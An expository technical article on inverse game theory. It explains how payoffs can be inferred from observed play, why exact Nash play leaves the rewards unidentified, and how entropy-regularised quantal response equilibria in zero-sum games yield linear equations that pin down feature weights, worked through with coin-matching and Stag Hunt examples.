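# Inferring reward functions from play in entropy-regularised competitive games

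## Games, rewards and the inverse problem

Inverse game theory studies how to infer players' rewards from their actions. Ordinary game theory takes the rewards as given and works out what the players will do. The inverse problem arises when someone can watch competitors act but cannot see their motives, as with bidders in an advertising auction or firms that set prices against each other. A closely related problem in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which usually deals with a single agent making a long sequence of decisions.

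Real players also make noisy choices, and researchers have recently found that this noise can help in inferring their rewards. If a player sometimes picks the second-best action, we learn something about how close that action is in value to the best one. Understanding why this matters requires some game theory and a look at what goes wrong when players never make mistakes.

### A game in one table

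Two players each hide a coin under a hand, heads or tails up, and then uncover the coins together. Player 1 wins if they match and player 2 wins if they don't. A match on heads is worth more than a match on tails:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 2 | −1 |
| Player 1: tails | −1 | 1 |

Each number is player 1's payoff for one combination of actions, which player 1 is assumed to be trying to increase. Machine learning researchers call this payoff a reward, and economists call it a utility. The table is a payoff matrix, written Q, with player 1's actions as rows and player 2's as columns. One table is enough because the game is zero-sum, meaning player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains. Other games need a second table for player 2.

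If player 1 always showed heads, a player 2 who noticed would win every round, so it helps to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available action, and is usually written μ for player 1 and ν for player 2. Player 1's average payoff is the sum of the entries of Q, each weighted by the probability that the players choose the corresponding pair of actions, or μᵀQν in matrix notation.

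A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. At equilibrium in the coin game, both players show heads with probability 2/5. If player 1 does this, player 2 loses an average of 2 × 2/5 − 1 × 3/5 = 1/5 per round by showing heads and −1 × 2/5 + 1 × 3/5 = 1/5 by showing tails, so player 2 has no reason to prefer either. The table is symmetric, so when player 2 shows heads with probability 2/5, player 1 earns an average of 1/5 from either action.

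The forward problem is to compute the strategies from Q, and the inverse problem is to infer Q from the strategies or, more realistically, from a list of rounds played.

An observer can predict the next round of the coin game by counting past heads, without knowing Q, but those counts no longer apply once the game changes. Suppose the prize for matching on heads rises from 2 to 5. Each player's equilibrium probability of heads then falls from 2/5 to 1/4. Player 2 now loses more when both show heads, and player 1 has to show heads less often to keep player 2 indifferent between heads and tails. An observer with only the old counts could not predict this fall, but one who knows Q can solve the new game. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about single agents: a slight change in the environment can make a copied behaviour useless, while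 the reward behind it still applies. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, give the example of recommending routes to drivers who are heading somewhere they have never been.

Others want to know the payoffs themselves. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, mention finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, suggest testing theories in the social sciences. If no payoffs could explain the data under a given model of behaviour, something is wrong with the model. They also imagine an economic mechanism that learns its users' utilities and adapts its rules, for instance to raise profits.

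### What exact equilibrium play leaves open

Suppose an observer watches the coin game long enough to be certain that each player plays heads 2/5 of the time. The observer also knows that the game is zero-sum and that the players are in exact Nash equilibrium. How much can the observer infer about Q?

A player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must get the same average payoff from both, because otherwise they would play only the better one. This gives two equations, one for each player, for the four unknown entries of Q. The solutions are all the games in which two heads pay x + 3k, two tails pay x + 2k and a mismatch pays x, for any numbers x and k.

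The true game has x = −1 and k = 1. Getting x wrong is fairly harmless, because x adds the same amount to every outcome, like an entry fee. Getting k wrong can lead to wrong predictions when the rewards change. An observer who settled on k = 10, and then heard that the prize for two heads had gone up by 3, would predict that player 1 now shows heads with probability 20/53 (about 0.38) instead of the correct 1/4. The error is worse at k = −1, where the players have swapped aims and player 1 is trying to *avoid* a match, even though the play looks exactly the same.

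At k = 0 every outcome has the same payoff, which is the best-known problem in the field. If all payoffs are zero, no player can gain by acting differently, so any behaviour is an equilibrium. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, use the all-zero matrix as their first illustration of the ambiguity, and Waugh and colleagues had done much the same fifteen years earlier. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude this solution by requiring each player's payoff parameters to add up to 1, which also fixes the scale. But they point out that in some families of games a nonzero constant payoff still satisfies this requirement and is equally uninformative.

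The feasible set is the set of all reward functions that would produce the observed behaviour, given some assumption about how players turn rewards into choices. A reward function is identifiable if the behaviour determines it uniquely, even if working it out would take unlimited data. In the coin game under exact Nash play, the feasible set is the whole two-parameter family above, so Q is not identifiable, however many rounds are observed. Sometimes the behaviour determines the reward only up to an additive constant, which for most purposes is as good as identifying it.

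Researchers disagree about what to do with a feasible set that has many members. One option is to pick one by some rule. Barbara and colleagues would rather estimate the whole set and delay the choice until someone needs to use the result, because the right choice may depend on the use, and because later knowledge (that the game is symmetric, say) can still narrow the set. This seems more honest, but it doesn't make the set any smaller, and if the set still contains the all-zero matrix, it permits every prediction.

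### A Stag Hunt with the wrong equilibria

The coin game's players are indifferent between their actions. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the trouble is just as bad when players are not indifferent. Their example is the Stag Hunt, a standard game in which two hunters do best by going after a stag together. It is not zero-sum, so payoffs must be given for both hunters. In their version, the hunters get 3 each if both choose Stag, 1 each if both choose Hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are Nash equilibria, because a hunter who switches alone gets nothing.

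Now an observer sees both hunters choose Stag, every time. If this is an equilibrium, player 1 must do at least as well with Stag as with Hare *when player 2 chooses Stag*, and the same must hold for player 2 with the roles reversed. That makes one inequality for each player. What player 1 would get from either action if player 2 chose Hare is left completely open, because player 2 never did. Freihaut and Ramponi write down two of the games that remain feasible:

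| Player 1, player 2 | True payoffs | First recovered game | Second recovered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first recovered game, Stag is better for each hunter whatever the other does, so (Hare, Hare) is no longer an equilibrium and the coordination problem disappears. The second game has the opposite fault, because it adds (Stag, Hare) and (Hare, Stag) as equilibria alongside (Stag, Stag). Its worst outcome is (Hare, Hare). Two agents trained on these payoffs could easily end up with one hunting stag and the other hare. In the true game, both would then get nothing, and the hare hunter could gain 3 by switching to stag.

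Freihaut and Ramponi call that last figure the Nash gap. It is the most any player could gain, under the true rewards, by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. They also build a game of many steps in which playing a wrong equilibrium at the start leaves the players in a bad position permanently, so the gap grows with the effective length of the game.

In the second recovered game, (Stag, Hare) is an equilibrium only because player 2 gets exactly 2 from both Stag and Hare when player 1 chooses Stag. This tie is needed only because each hunter has just two actions. If each had a third, the observed equilibrium would constrain only the payoffs in its own row and column, and the other four cells could hold any equilibria one likes without ties.

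This problem is also worse in games than for single agents, because different equilibria of one game can have very different values, like the 3 and the 1 in the Stag Hunt. A single agent's optimal plans all have the same value, so it doesn't much matter which one an observer sees or a trained agent picks. Freihaut and Ramponi consider defining the feasible set by *all* the equilibria of the true game, which would rule out both of the recovered games above. But an observer normally sees only one equilibrium, and in general even computing one is intractable.

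### Too loose and too strict

Besides ruling out too little, the assumption of exact equilibrium play can rule out too much on weak evidence. In an example from Barbara and colleagues, player 2 always plays the first column and player 1 always plays the second row. This shows only that, in that column, the second row gives player 1 at least as high a payoff as the first. If player 1 instead plays the first row once in a million rounds, the two payoffs must be equal, because an exact equilibrium player uses an action only if no other action is better. This tiny change in behaviour reduces a broad range of possible payoffs to a single line, yet a record of a few thousand rounds would probably look identical in both cases. Barbara and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no finite amount of data is enough to recover the exact feasible set, unless one assumes that players use each of their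 actions with at least some minimum frequency.

If players are assumed to be in exact equilibrium, a single mistaken action implies that the player was perfectly indifferent between it and the other actions they play. But people do make mistakes, and Waugh and colleagues observe that once trivial answers like the all-zero reward are excluded, there may be no reward under which the behaviour is optimal, because the agents are imperfect and the observer's model of their world is only approximate.

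### From single agents to noisy competitors

Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before computer scientists did. In the theory of revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in the 1930s, they test whether any utility function could explain what a shopper buys at various prices. Stuart Russell brought the idea to machine learning in 1998, when he introduced inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with seeing at once that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Ng and Russell later described the full set of rewards that make a given behaviour optimal. To choose among them, they suggested the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms its alternatives by the largest margin, which makes the task a linear program, an optimisation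 problem that computers solve quickly.

Waugh and colleagues extended the inverse problem to games. They replaced optimality with regret, the amount a player would have gained by some systematic switch, such as playing tails every time they had meant to play heads. The observer doesn't know the payoffs, but assumes they are weighted sums of known features of each outcome. Whatever the weights are, the predicted play must leave the players with no more regret than the observed play did. Usually infinitely many predictions meet this condition, so the observer chooses the most random one, which has maximum entropy. The method also carries over to new games with the same features, assuming that players who had little regret in the old game will have little in the new one. The observer uses entropy only to choose among predictions, and does not assume that the players themselves behave randomly.

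Finding a Nash equilibrium from known payoffs is intractable in general, even with two players. Kuleshov and Schrijvers showed that finding payoffs that fit a known equilibrium takes only polynomial time in a large class of games, where a few parameters describe the payoffs and the observer knows the game's structure (which players affect which others, for example). If the observer has to infer the structure too, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Even when a fast algorithm exists, many different payoffs fit the same equilibrium, so finding some that fit doesn't identify the ones the players actually have. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem practical at scale by splitting the N-agent problem into N single-agent problems, but the rewards they learned in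 the straightforward way tended to lack any insightful structure.

Inferring rewards became more tractable once players were assumed to choose partly at random. For single agents, Cao and colleagues assumed that the agent values some randomness in its own choices (entropy regularisation). They worked out exactly which rewards fit the agent's behaviour, and when observing it in more than one environment determines the reward up to a constant. In *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied games where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Earlier work had shown that similar inference problems are intractable when players are perfectly rational, but Wu and colleagues could guarantee efficient learning when the follower is imperfectly rational. Intuitively, the frequencies of a noisy player's choices reveal how much better one action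 is than another, whereas a perfectly rational player's choice reveals only which action is best.

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, applied the same idea to two-player zero-sum games, both one-shot and multi-step. One use they have in mind is auditing rival firms' pricing algorithms. They note that prices set by these algorithms can drift above the competitive level without any explicit agreement. Like Waugh and colleagues, they assume that payoffs are weighted sums of known features, but they take the observed play to be an equilibrium of noisy players. They derive the exact condition under which that play determines the weights, and where the condition fails, they estimate the set of all weights consistent with the play.

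## How entropy regularisation determines play

In the model that Liao and colleagues use, players care about their payoffs and also about how random their own choices are. The measure of randomness is Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory. For a mixed strategy π it is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over the available actions and log is the natural logarithm. A player who always does the same thing has an entropy of 0. Entropy is highest, at log m, when all m actions are equally likely. For a coin that maximum is about 0.69, and a player who shows heads one time in ten has an entropy of about 0.33.

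Player 1 then chooses μ to maximise, and player 2 chooses ν to minimise, the expression

μᵀQν + τH(μ) − τH(ν).

The temperature τ sets how much payoff one unit of entropy is worth. Player 2 tries to minimise the whole expression, so the minus sign before H(ν) rewards player 2 for mixing. Player 1's entropy bonus also counts as a loss for player 2, which keeps the game zero-sum. This doesn't change how player 2 plays, because player 2 can't affect H(μ).

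### Deriving the logit formula

Hold player 2's strategy fixed, and write r(a) for player 1's expected payoff from action a, which is the a-th entry of Qν. Player 1 now has to maximise

Σ μ(a)r(a) − τ Σ μ(a) log μ(a).

If player 1 adds a sliver of probability to action a, this sum changes at the rate r(a) − τ log μ(a) − τ. The rate is high if the action pays well, and also if player 1 rarely uses it, because using a rare action more often adds a lot of entropy. At the best mix the rate must be the same for every action. Otherwise player 1 could do better by moving some probability from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate. So r(a) − τ log μ(a) is the same number for all actions, and since the probabilities add up to 1,

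μ(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ exp(r(a′)/τ).

The same steps work for player 2, except that player 2 wants player 1's payoff to be low. If c(b) is player 1's expected payoff when player 2 chooses b, which is the b-th entry of Qᵀμ, then

ν(b) = exp(−c(b)/τ) / Σ exp(−c(b′)/τ).

These are the logit formulas. They are easier to interpret as a comparison of two actions:

log(μ(a)/μ(a′)) = (r(a) − r(a′))/τ.

The left side is a log-ratio, the logarithm of how many times more often player 1 chooses a than a′. At τ = 1, player 1 chooses an action about 2.7 times as often as another worth 1 less, and about 7.4 times as often as one worth 2 less.

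Only differences in payoff appear in this equation, so adding 10 to every payoff does not change the probabilities of the actions. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that an older rule, from the psychologist Duncan Luce, lacks this property. Luce's rule makes the probability of an action proportional to its payoff, so payoffs of 1 and 3 give probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, while payoffs of 11 and 13 give 11/24 and 13/24. The rule also makes no sense for negative payoffs, which every zero-sum game has unless all its payoffs are zero.

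An exponential is never zero, so every action gets some probability, however bad it is. An observer can therefore learn from how often a player chooses even a very bad action. Entropy has this effect because the term −τ log μ(a) grows without limit as μ(a) shrinks, so a player always gains by putting a little probability on an unused action. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) compares entropy with a quadratic penalty, half the sum of the squared probabilities, which lacks this property. With two actions and that penalty, a player drops the worse action completely once its payoff is at least 1 lower than the better one's. Under the logit formula with τ = 1, a player still chooses an action that is worse by 1 about 27% of the time, and one that is worse by 5 about 0.7% of the time.

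### One solution for every temperature

Each player's formula depends on the other player's strategy. A pair (μ, ν) that satisfies both formulas is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. Both players choose noisily, and each responds to the other's actual action frequencies, noise included.

A zero-sum game has exactly one such pair for every τ above zero. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one exists. To see that there can't be two, suppose (μ, ν) and (μ′, ν′) were both equilibria. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so μ and μ′ would both be best replies to ν′. But entropy is strictly concave, so if μ and μ′ were different, the strategy halfway between them would have more entropy than the average of the two. Against ν′, it would earn the average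 of their payoffs and a larger-than-average entropy bonus, making it a better reply than either. Hence μ and μ′ must be the same strategy, and a similar argument applies to ν and ν′.

The coin game illustrates this. Player 1 shows heads more often when player 2 does, while player 2 shows heads less often when player 1 shows it more. One response curve therefore rises and the other falls, so they can cross only once. In games that are not zero-sum, both curves can rise, and there may be several noisy equilibria.

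Uniqueness also means that the all-zero payoff matrix is no longer consistent with every behaviour, as it was under exact equilibrium play. With τ above zero, players whose payoffs are all zero maximise only entropy, so they choose all their actions equally often. An observer who knows that the players are in a QRE and sees uneven play can therefore rule out the all-zero matrix.

As τ goes to infinity, payoffs stop mattering and both players mix evenly over their actions. As τ goes to zero, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, and if the game has several, it approaches the one with the most entropy. Player 1's entropy lies between 0 and log m, so player 1 gives up at most τ log m in expected payoff compared with a best response. For player 2 the bound is τ log n.

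### The coin game with noise

Recall that the coin game's payoff matrix is Q = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]. Let p and q be the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 show heads. Heads earns player 1 an average of 3q − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2q, a difference of 5q − 2. For player 2 the advantage of heads over tails is 2 − 5p. The logit formulas become

log(p/(1 − p)) = (5q − 2)/τ and log(q/(1 − q)) = (2 − 5p)/τ.

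These equations have no neat solution, but a computer finds one easily:

| τ | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 (Nash) | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.380 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 0.517 | 0.427 |
| 5 | 0.518 | 0.471 |
| infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 |

As the temperature rises, player 1's probability of heads climbs from 0.4 to above 0.5 and then returns towards 0.5, while player 2's first falls below 0.4 and then rises towards 0.5. At high temperatures player 2 shows heads almost half the time, which makes heads the better choice for player 1, so player 1 leans slightly towards it. Player 2 does badly when both show heads, and so leans towards tails. As the temperature falls, player 1 reacts more and more strongly to player 2's tails. A QRE therefore differs from a Nash equilibrium with noise added, because each player also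 adjusts to the other's noise.

At τ = 1, heads earns player 1 an average of 0.173 and tails 0.218. The gap is only 0.045, so player 1 mixes almost evenly. Player 2 loses an average of 0.466 by showing heads and 0.023 by showing tails, but still shows heads 39% of the time. In the Nash equilibrium, both players' gaps would be zero. If player 2 always showed tails and player 1 didn't react, player 2 would lose about 0.17 less per round, which is well within the bound of log 2, or 0.69.

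### Finding the equilibrium

Alternating between the two formulas fails to solve them at τ = 1. The method is to pick some p, compute player 2's logit response q, compute player 1's response to that q, and repeat. Starting from p = 0.5, which is already close to the answer of 0.489, the successive values of p are 0.472, 0.514, 0.452, 0.544, 0.410 and 0.607. Eventually p oscillates between about 0.18 and 0.85.

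Alternation fails here because it makes a small error in p grow. Near the equilibrium, a small increase in p lowers player 2's response q by 5q(1 − q) ≈ 1.19 times as much, and a small increase in q raises player 1's response by 5p(1 − p) ≈ 1.25 times as much. One full round multiplies the error by about −1.5, so each new value of p is on the opposite side of the equilibrium and further from it. At τ = 2 the players respond less sharply, so the multiplier is only about −0.4 and alternation works.

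In *Doing statistical game theory*, a tutorial for the game-solving software Gambit, Turocy (2016) says of people who compute QREs by this kind of iteration: "These are wrong; do not listen to them!" Gambit instead traces how the equilibrium changes as the noise level changes, much like going through the table above in very small steps.

A player can also approach the equilibrium by changing strategy more gradually. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, study a simple version in which both players update at the same time. With a step size η, the rule for each player's log-ratio is

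new log-ratio = (old log-ratio + η × current payoff gap) / (1 + ητ).

Their theorem guarantees convergence in a zero-sum game if η is at most τ/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. In the coin game L is 2, so at τ = 1 the largest guaranteed step is 1/4. With that step, the new log-ratio is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the full logit response's. If both players start at 0.5, p and q are 0.490 and 0.373 after ten updates. After twenty, they are 0.488 and 0.394, within 0.003 of the solution. The bound is rather conservative here, since play that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges with any weight below about 80% on the full response.

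Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, add a prediction step. They start from an ideal update in which each player responds to the strategy the opponent is about to adopt. With the right step size, this update would reach the equilibrium in a single move, but no one could carry it out, so their practical method approximates it. Both players take a provisional damped step, then each updates their original strategy in response to the opponent's provisional one. If the step size η is at most 1/(τ + 2L), which is 1/5 in the coin game, the distance to the equilibrium (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions) shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ητ)ᵗ after t updates. In the coin game, a step size of 1/5 shrinks the distance by at least 20% per update on average.

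Players using this method need to see only the expected payoff of each of their own actions, not the payoff matrix or each other's actions. The number of updates required depends mainly on the ratio L/τ and hardly at all on the number of actions. Cen and colleagues also prove that the log-ratios converge. This matters because the inverse problem depends on the log-ratios, and two strategies can be close in probability but far apart in log-ratios if some actions are very rare.

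These results about computing an equilibrium also bear on whether an observer should expect to see one. If two players in the coin game at τ = 1 each adopted the full logit response to the other's latest strategy, their strategies would never converge, and the formulas would not describe their average play. The inverse method assumes that the players have finished any learning by the time they are observed.

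### Mistakes, tastes and training terms

Player 2 shows heads 39% of the time, which lowers its payoff by about 0.17 per round. This could be a mistake, a preference or a product of training. The same formula applies in each case, but the interpretation of the recovered payoffs depends on which explanation is correct.

McKelvey and Palfrey treated the noise as error. In their model, a player misjudges the expected payoff of each action by a random amount, then picks the action that looks best. If the errors are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right) with scale τ, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. The chance that action a looks better than a′ is then 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(a′))/τ)), which is the logit formula for two actions. At τ = 1 the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is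 large for payoffs that run from −1 to 2. On this account, the payoffs represent what player 2 really wants, and player 2 would be better off judging them more accurately.

The weak point is the assumption that errors follow an extreme-value distribution. Normally distributed errors seem at least as natural, and they lead to a slightly different formula, called probit. Matějka and McKay note in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that, among models of this kind, only extreme-value errors produce the logit formula, and that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why errors should take that form. The choice of distribution matters. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that if errors may be distributed differently for different actions, a QRE can produce any choice frequencies in which every action has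 positive probability.

Haile and colleagues also mention that an "error" need not be a mistake. It may stand for something that affects the player's payoff but is missing from the observer's payoff matrix, such as a passing whim to show heads. In that case, player 2 is choosing well each time, given their full payoffs.

The objective at the start of this section suggests a different account, in which players value randomness itself or find it hard to be precise. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe a player who maximises payoff minus a penalty, and connect this to older work on games with control costs, where a player must spend effort to act reliably. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, derive the logit formula from the effort it takes to avoid slips when carrying out a decision. This account explains player 2's behaviour. Showing tails every time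 would improve player 2's payoff by 0.17 but lose 0.67 in entropy, so player 2 is already doing as well as possible while entropy carries this much weight.

Matějka and McKay derive a logit formula from limited attention. Their decision-maker doesn't know the payoff of each action and can learn more, but each unit of information reduces its net payoff by λ, which takes the place of τ in the formula. The ordinary logit formula follows only if the actions look alike beforehand. If one looks more promising from the start, it gets an extra weight unrelated to its actual payoff, and an observer using the ordinary formula would mistake that weight for a reward.

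Their model also avoids an objection to logit that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose player 1 has two identical coins, and an observer counts heads on each coin as a separate action but tails on either coin as a single action. Against the same player 2, the logit formula predicts heads 66% of the time instead of 49%, although nothing important has changed. A player who knows that the coins are equivalent would ignore the duplicate. So anyone who applies the logit formula has to list the actions as the players see them.

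For artificial agents, the entropy term may be part of the training objective. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, note that engineers widely use it to stabilise training and to make agents explore. It helps stability because simple gradient methods without regularisation can cycle or diverge, even in small zero-sum games. Sokota and colleagues used their damped rule to train neural networks through self-play on versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see all of their opponent's moves.

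In such cases the noise needs no psychological explanation, and the developers know τ because they set it. But they often don't want noisy play for its own sake. Cen and colleagues use a small τ to approximate a Nash equilibrium, and suggest lowering it in stages during training. An agent's final play then reflects the last value of τ. Developers can also remove the randomness after training by having the agent always take its most probable action, but an observer then loses the information in the noise.

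## What one equilibrium reveals about payoffs

Suppose an observer has watched two noisy players long enough to know their strategies μ and ν exactly, and also knows the temperature τ. The logit formulas then become linear equations in the unknown payoffs, but there are too few equations to determine the payoffs. Even in the coin game, the observer can't tell from them whether player 1 wants to match or mismatch.

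### From frequencies to linear equations

The log-ratio form of the logit formula compares two actions at a time. Liao and colleagues apply it with each player's first action as the reference. For every other action a of player 1, this gives

Σ ν(b) [Q(a,b) − Q(1,b)] = τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)),

where the sum runs over player 2's actions. For every other action b of player 2, it gives

Σ μ(a) [Q(a,b) − Q(a,1)] = −τ log(ν(b)/ν(1)),

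where the sum runs over player 1's actions. The minus sign appears because player 2 wants Q to be low. The observer knows everything on the right, and the unknown payoffs on the left are multiplied only by known probabilities. Player 1 contributes m − 1 equations and player 2 contributes n − 1, so there are m + n − 2 in total. If the observer didn't know τ, the equations would determine only the payoffs divided by τ, as Virk and colleagues point out.

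In the coin game at τ = 1, player 1 shows heads with probability 0.489 and player 2 with probability 0.391. With tails as the reference action, the two equations are

0.391 [Q(H,H) − Q(T,H)] + 0.609 [Q(H,T) − Q(T,T)] = −0.045

0.489 [Q(H,H) − Q(H,T)] + 0.511 [Q(T,H) − Q(T,T)] = 0.443.

The first equation implies that heads gives player 1 an average payoff 0.045 lower than tails does against this player 2. The second implies that heads gives player 2 an average payoff 0.443 lower than tails does against this player 1.

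These two numbers are all that the play reveals about the payoffs. The observer can use the second to work out how much payoff player 2 loses per round through noise, without knowing any entry of Q. But the observer can't tell what payoff player 1 would get from heads against a player 2 who played differently.

Freihaut and Ramponi make the same point in general. If we hold player 2's strategy fixed, player 1 faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the theory of such problems lets us recover only the reward for each of player 1's actions, averaged over what player 2 does. Under the zero-sum assumption, player 2's behaviour also carries information about Q. This adds equations, but not enough to determine Q, because a payoff depends on a pair of actions while each strategy gives probabilities for only one player's actions.

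Recording which pairs of actions occur together doesn't help either. The players choose independently, so the frequency of each pair is the product of the two actions' separate frequencies.

### Counting what is left open

A payoff matrix has mn entries, and the play provides m + n − 2 equations. One of the dimensions left over is the constant that anyone can add to every payoff without affecting behaviour. That leaves

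mn − (m + n − 2) − 1 = (m − 1)(n − 1)

dimensions that do matter and that the play does not determine. In the coin game there is one. If both players have three actions there are four, and if both have ten there are 81, with only 18 equations for 100 payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi also argue by counting. They overstate the number of unknowns by squaring it, but their conclusion is still correct.

This count is the same as for exact Nash play in which both players use all their actions. Each player must then be indifferent between those actions, which again gives m + n − 2 equations, but with zeros on the right-hand side. So noise does not reduce the dimension of the feasible set.

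Noise rules out the all-zero matrix when play is uneven. It also makes the players use every action, so each action gives the observer an equation. In the Stag Hunt, the hunters never chose Hare, so the observer had only inequalities.

### Any interaction fits the same play

We can work out exactly what remains free. Take any matrix K with m rows and n columns, and define

α(a) = τ log μ(a) − (Kν)(a)

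β(b) = −τ log ν(b) − (Kᵀμ)(b)

Q(a,b) = α(a) + β(b) + K(a,b).

Here α(a) is an amount player 1 gets for choosing a, whatever player 2 does, and β(b) is an amount player 1 gets whenever player 2 chooses b.

Suppose two players with the payoff matrix Q use the strategies μ and ν. Player 1's expected payoff from action a is α(a) + (Kν)(a) plus the average of β, which is the same for every a. By the definition of α, this equals τ log μ(a) plus a constant. The logit formula divides by τ and exponentiates, so the constant cancels and the result is μ(a). When player 2 chooses b, player 1's expected payoff is −τ log ν(b) plus a constant, so the formula for player 2 gives ν(b). Therefore μ and ν form a quantal response equilibrium of Q, and since a zero-sum game has only one, these players would behave as observed.

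This works for every K. It also covers every payoff matrix that fits the play, because if Q is such a matrix, we can take K = Q, and α and β are then constants.

The interaction part of a payoff matrix is the part that makes the value of one player's action depend on the other's action. In a game with two actions each, a single number measures it:

Q(H,H) − Q(H,T) − Q(T,H) + Q(T,T).

The interaction is how much player 1's advantage from heads over tails grows when player 2 switches from tails to heads. In the coin game it is 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. Larger games have (m − 1)(n − 1) such numbers, one for each pair of non-reference actions, which is also the number of free dimensions. Adding α and β doesn't change any of them, so whatever interaction an observer chooses, some α and β will make it fit the equilibrium. The observer therefore can't learn anything about the interaction from one equilibrium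 without assuming something about the structure of the payoffs.

The table shows three games that produce the same play at τ = 1. The first is the true coin game with 1 subtracted from every payoff, so that the payoff for two tails is 0 in all three games.

| | Interaction 5 (true) | Interaction 0 | Interaction −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1 | 0.398 | −0.204 |
| Heads, tails | −2 | −0.045 | 1.909 |
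| Tails, heads | −2 | 0.443 | 2.887 |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 shows heads | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
| The same, after the heads prize rises by 3 | 0.417 | 0.567 | 0.813 |

In the middle game, heads is worse than tails by 0.045 for player 1 and by 0.443 for player 2, whatever the other player does, so each player can ignore the other. In the last game, player 1 is trying to mismatch player 2's choice.

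In the bottom row, a bigger prize for two heads makes player 1 show heads *less* often in the true game, as it would under exact equilibrium play. An observer who had settled on either of the other games would wrongly predict an increase.

### Assuming that payoffs depend on known features

Observers usually know something about the game. Liao and colleagues assume that they know which properties of an outcome affect the payoff, but not how much each one counts. A feature map φ lists d properties of each pair of actions, and the payoff is a weighted sum of them:

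Q(a,b) = θ₁φ₁(a,b) + … + θ_d φ_d(a,b).

For two rival shops, the properties might be the gap between their prices and whether both are holding a sale. The unknowns are now the d weights instead of the mn payoffs, and they enter the same m + n − 2 equations. In player 1's equation for action a, the coefficients of the weights are

Σ ν(b) [φ(a,b) − φ(1,b)],

and in player 2's equation for action b they are

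Σ μ(a) [φ(a,b) − φ(a,1)].

Stacking these rows gives a matrix X with m + n − 2 rows and d columns. Liao and colleagues prove that the play determines the weights uniquely if and only if X has rank d, meaning that its columns are linearly independent. If two different sets of weights both satisfied the equations, X times their difference would be zero, which is impossible when the columns are independent. If the columns are dependent, X times some nonzero vector is zero, and adding that vector to the true weights gives another solution.

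The simplest case has one unknown. Suppose the observer of the coin game knows every payoff except the one for two heads, so that Q = [[x, −1], [−1, 1]]. The known payoffs can move to the right-hand side. Player 1's equation is then

0.391 (x + 1) − 0.609 × 2 = −0.045,

which gives x = 2, the correct answer. Player 2's equation also gives x = 2.

With two equations for one unknown, the observer can check the assumptions. If the observer wrongly believed that two tails pay 1.5 instead of 1, player 1's equation would give x = 2.78 and player 2's would give x = 2.52. The mismatch would show that an assumption was wrong, but not which one. In general there are m + n − 2 − d spare equations when the rank condition holds. But the equations can agree even when an assumption is wrong. An observer who took the three known payoffs from the middle column of the table would get x = 0.398 from both equations.

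### When noise makes the difference

A more interesting case has two unknowns. Suppose the observer knows only that a mismatch pays the same whichever player shows heads. Since a constant doesn't matter, we can set that payoff to 0 and write θ₁ for the payoff from two heads and θ₂ for the payoff from two tails. The equations become

0.391θ₁ − 0.609θ₂ = −0.045

0.489θ₁ − 0.511θ₂ = 0.443.

Apart from rounding, the solution is θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 2, which are the true payoffs with 1 added to each. From one modest assumption about the rules, the observer has learned that player 1 wants to match and how much more a match on heads is worth than a match on tails.

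Under exact Nash play, the same assumption would have been useless, because every game that fits the play already has equal payoffs for mismatches. Both equations would be 0.4θ₁ − 0.6θ₂ = 0, which doesn't determine even the signs of θ₁ and θ₂. Noise makes the players' frequencies differ, so the two equations contain different information.

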